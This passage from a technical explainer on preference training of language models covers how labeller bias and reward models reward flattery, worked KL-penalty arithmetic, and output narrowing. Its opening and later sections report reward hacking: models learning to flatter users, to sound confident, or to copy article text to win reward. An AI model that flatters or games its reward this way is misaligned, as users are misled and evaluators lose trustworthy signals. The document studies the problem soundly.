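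Flattery and a confident tone can earn undeserved high scores from labellers as well as from the reward model. People who can't easily check an answer may prefer one that agrees with them or sounds confident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it made the model too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

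A small bias among labellers can make flattery much more common, even if the reward model fits their choices perfectly. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. Such a reward model gives the more flattering answer an extra reward of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If 10 percent of the reference model's answers are flattering, the optimal policy's share is 45 percent at β = 0.1 and 99 percent at β = 0.03.

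Such exploits are therefore harder to catch by reading samples. Anyone can see when a review turns into gibberish or a story ends in an unexplained wedding, but a slightly too agreeable answer looks fine to the kind of person whose choices trained the reward model. The problem shows up only when someone compares many answers or checks the facts.

### Whether preference training narrows output

Policies trained on sentiment rewards produced less varied text, most obviously when they repeated one sentence of praise. Researchers disagree about whether preference training also reduces variety and about what causes the reduction.

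Zeng and colleagues partly blame the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over texts the policy writes, so it rises sharply when the policy writes unusual text but barely changes when the policy stops writing something. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers equally often. If the policy gives the second answer only 1 percent of the time, the usual KL divergence is 0.64 nats. If the policy gives that answer once in 10,000 times, the divergence is still only 0.69. Averaging over the reference model's texts instead gives 1.6 and 3.9 nats, so this "forward" KL keeps growing as the answer disappears. Zeng and colleagues add a forward KL term to DPO and report a better balance between quality and variety on both film reviews and dialogue.

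The formula for the optimal policy suggests a different cause. Even with the usual penalty, the optimal policy keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so any narrowing at the optimum must come from differences in reward. Any other narrowing must come from training that fails to reach the optimum. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of only 0.46 is enough to turn an even split into 99 to 1.

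Preference models probably create many such gaps, because they score every quality that influenced the labellers and estimate each one imperfectly. A classifier's probability creates fewer among texts it already scores as clearly positive. If so, training on preferences could narrow output more than training on a sentiment probability does, at the same β and score range.

The summarization policy trained by Ziegler and colleagues shows why "narrowing" is hard to measure. It nearly always copied text from the articles, so its writing had become much less varied. But it copied different parts of different articles and seldom repeated itself within a summary. Some loss of variety is also intended, since a policy that stops giving false answers gives a smaller range of answers. A useful test would take answers that people rate equally good and check whether training changed their relative frequencies.

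### Which kinds of result carry over

Training works almost the same way with a reward model trained on preferences. PPO, DPO and the formula for the optimal policy take scores or choices as given, so it makes no mathematical difference whether a classifier or a preference model supplies them. The main practical differences are that the reward has a different scale and that preference data don't determine its level for each prompt.

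Rankings of methods carry over poorly to reward models trained on preferences. If a method works on film reviews, it is reasonable to try it on a preference task, and if it fails on film reviews, there is good reason to doubt it. But the reversal between DPO and PPO shows that using data from another model, or tuning better, can matter more than the choice of method.

The general pattern of exploits carries over reliably to reward models trained on preferences, but the specific exploits do not. Narrow classifiers and preference-trained reward models both favour features that accompanied good labels in their training data, and both become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that data. Tests with a sentiment classifier would not have predicted copied summaries or flattery, because those exploits depend on how people judge.

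Much of the evidence on remedies comes from preference models. Researchers tested ensembles and reshaped rewards mainly on these models, so their value for narrow classifiers is inferred. Limiting the KL divergence works for both, though Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping early. Fresh human labels seem more useful when the task is broad, provided the labellers judge the right thing.

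Evidence is most limited for changes inside the model. The probes that Marks and colleagues applied to preference-trained models may simply have recognised harmful language. A better experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one on a sentiment classifier and the other on human choices about sentiment, and compare how their activations changed.
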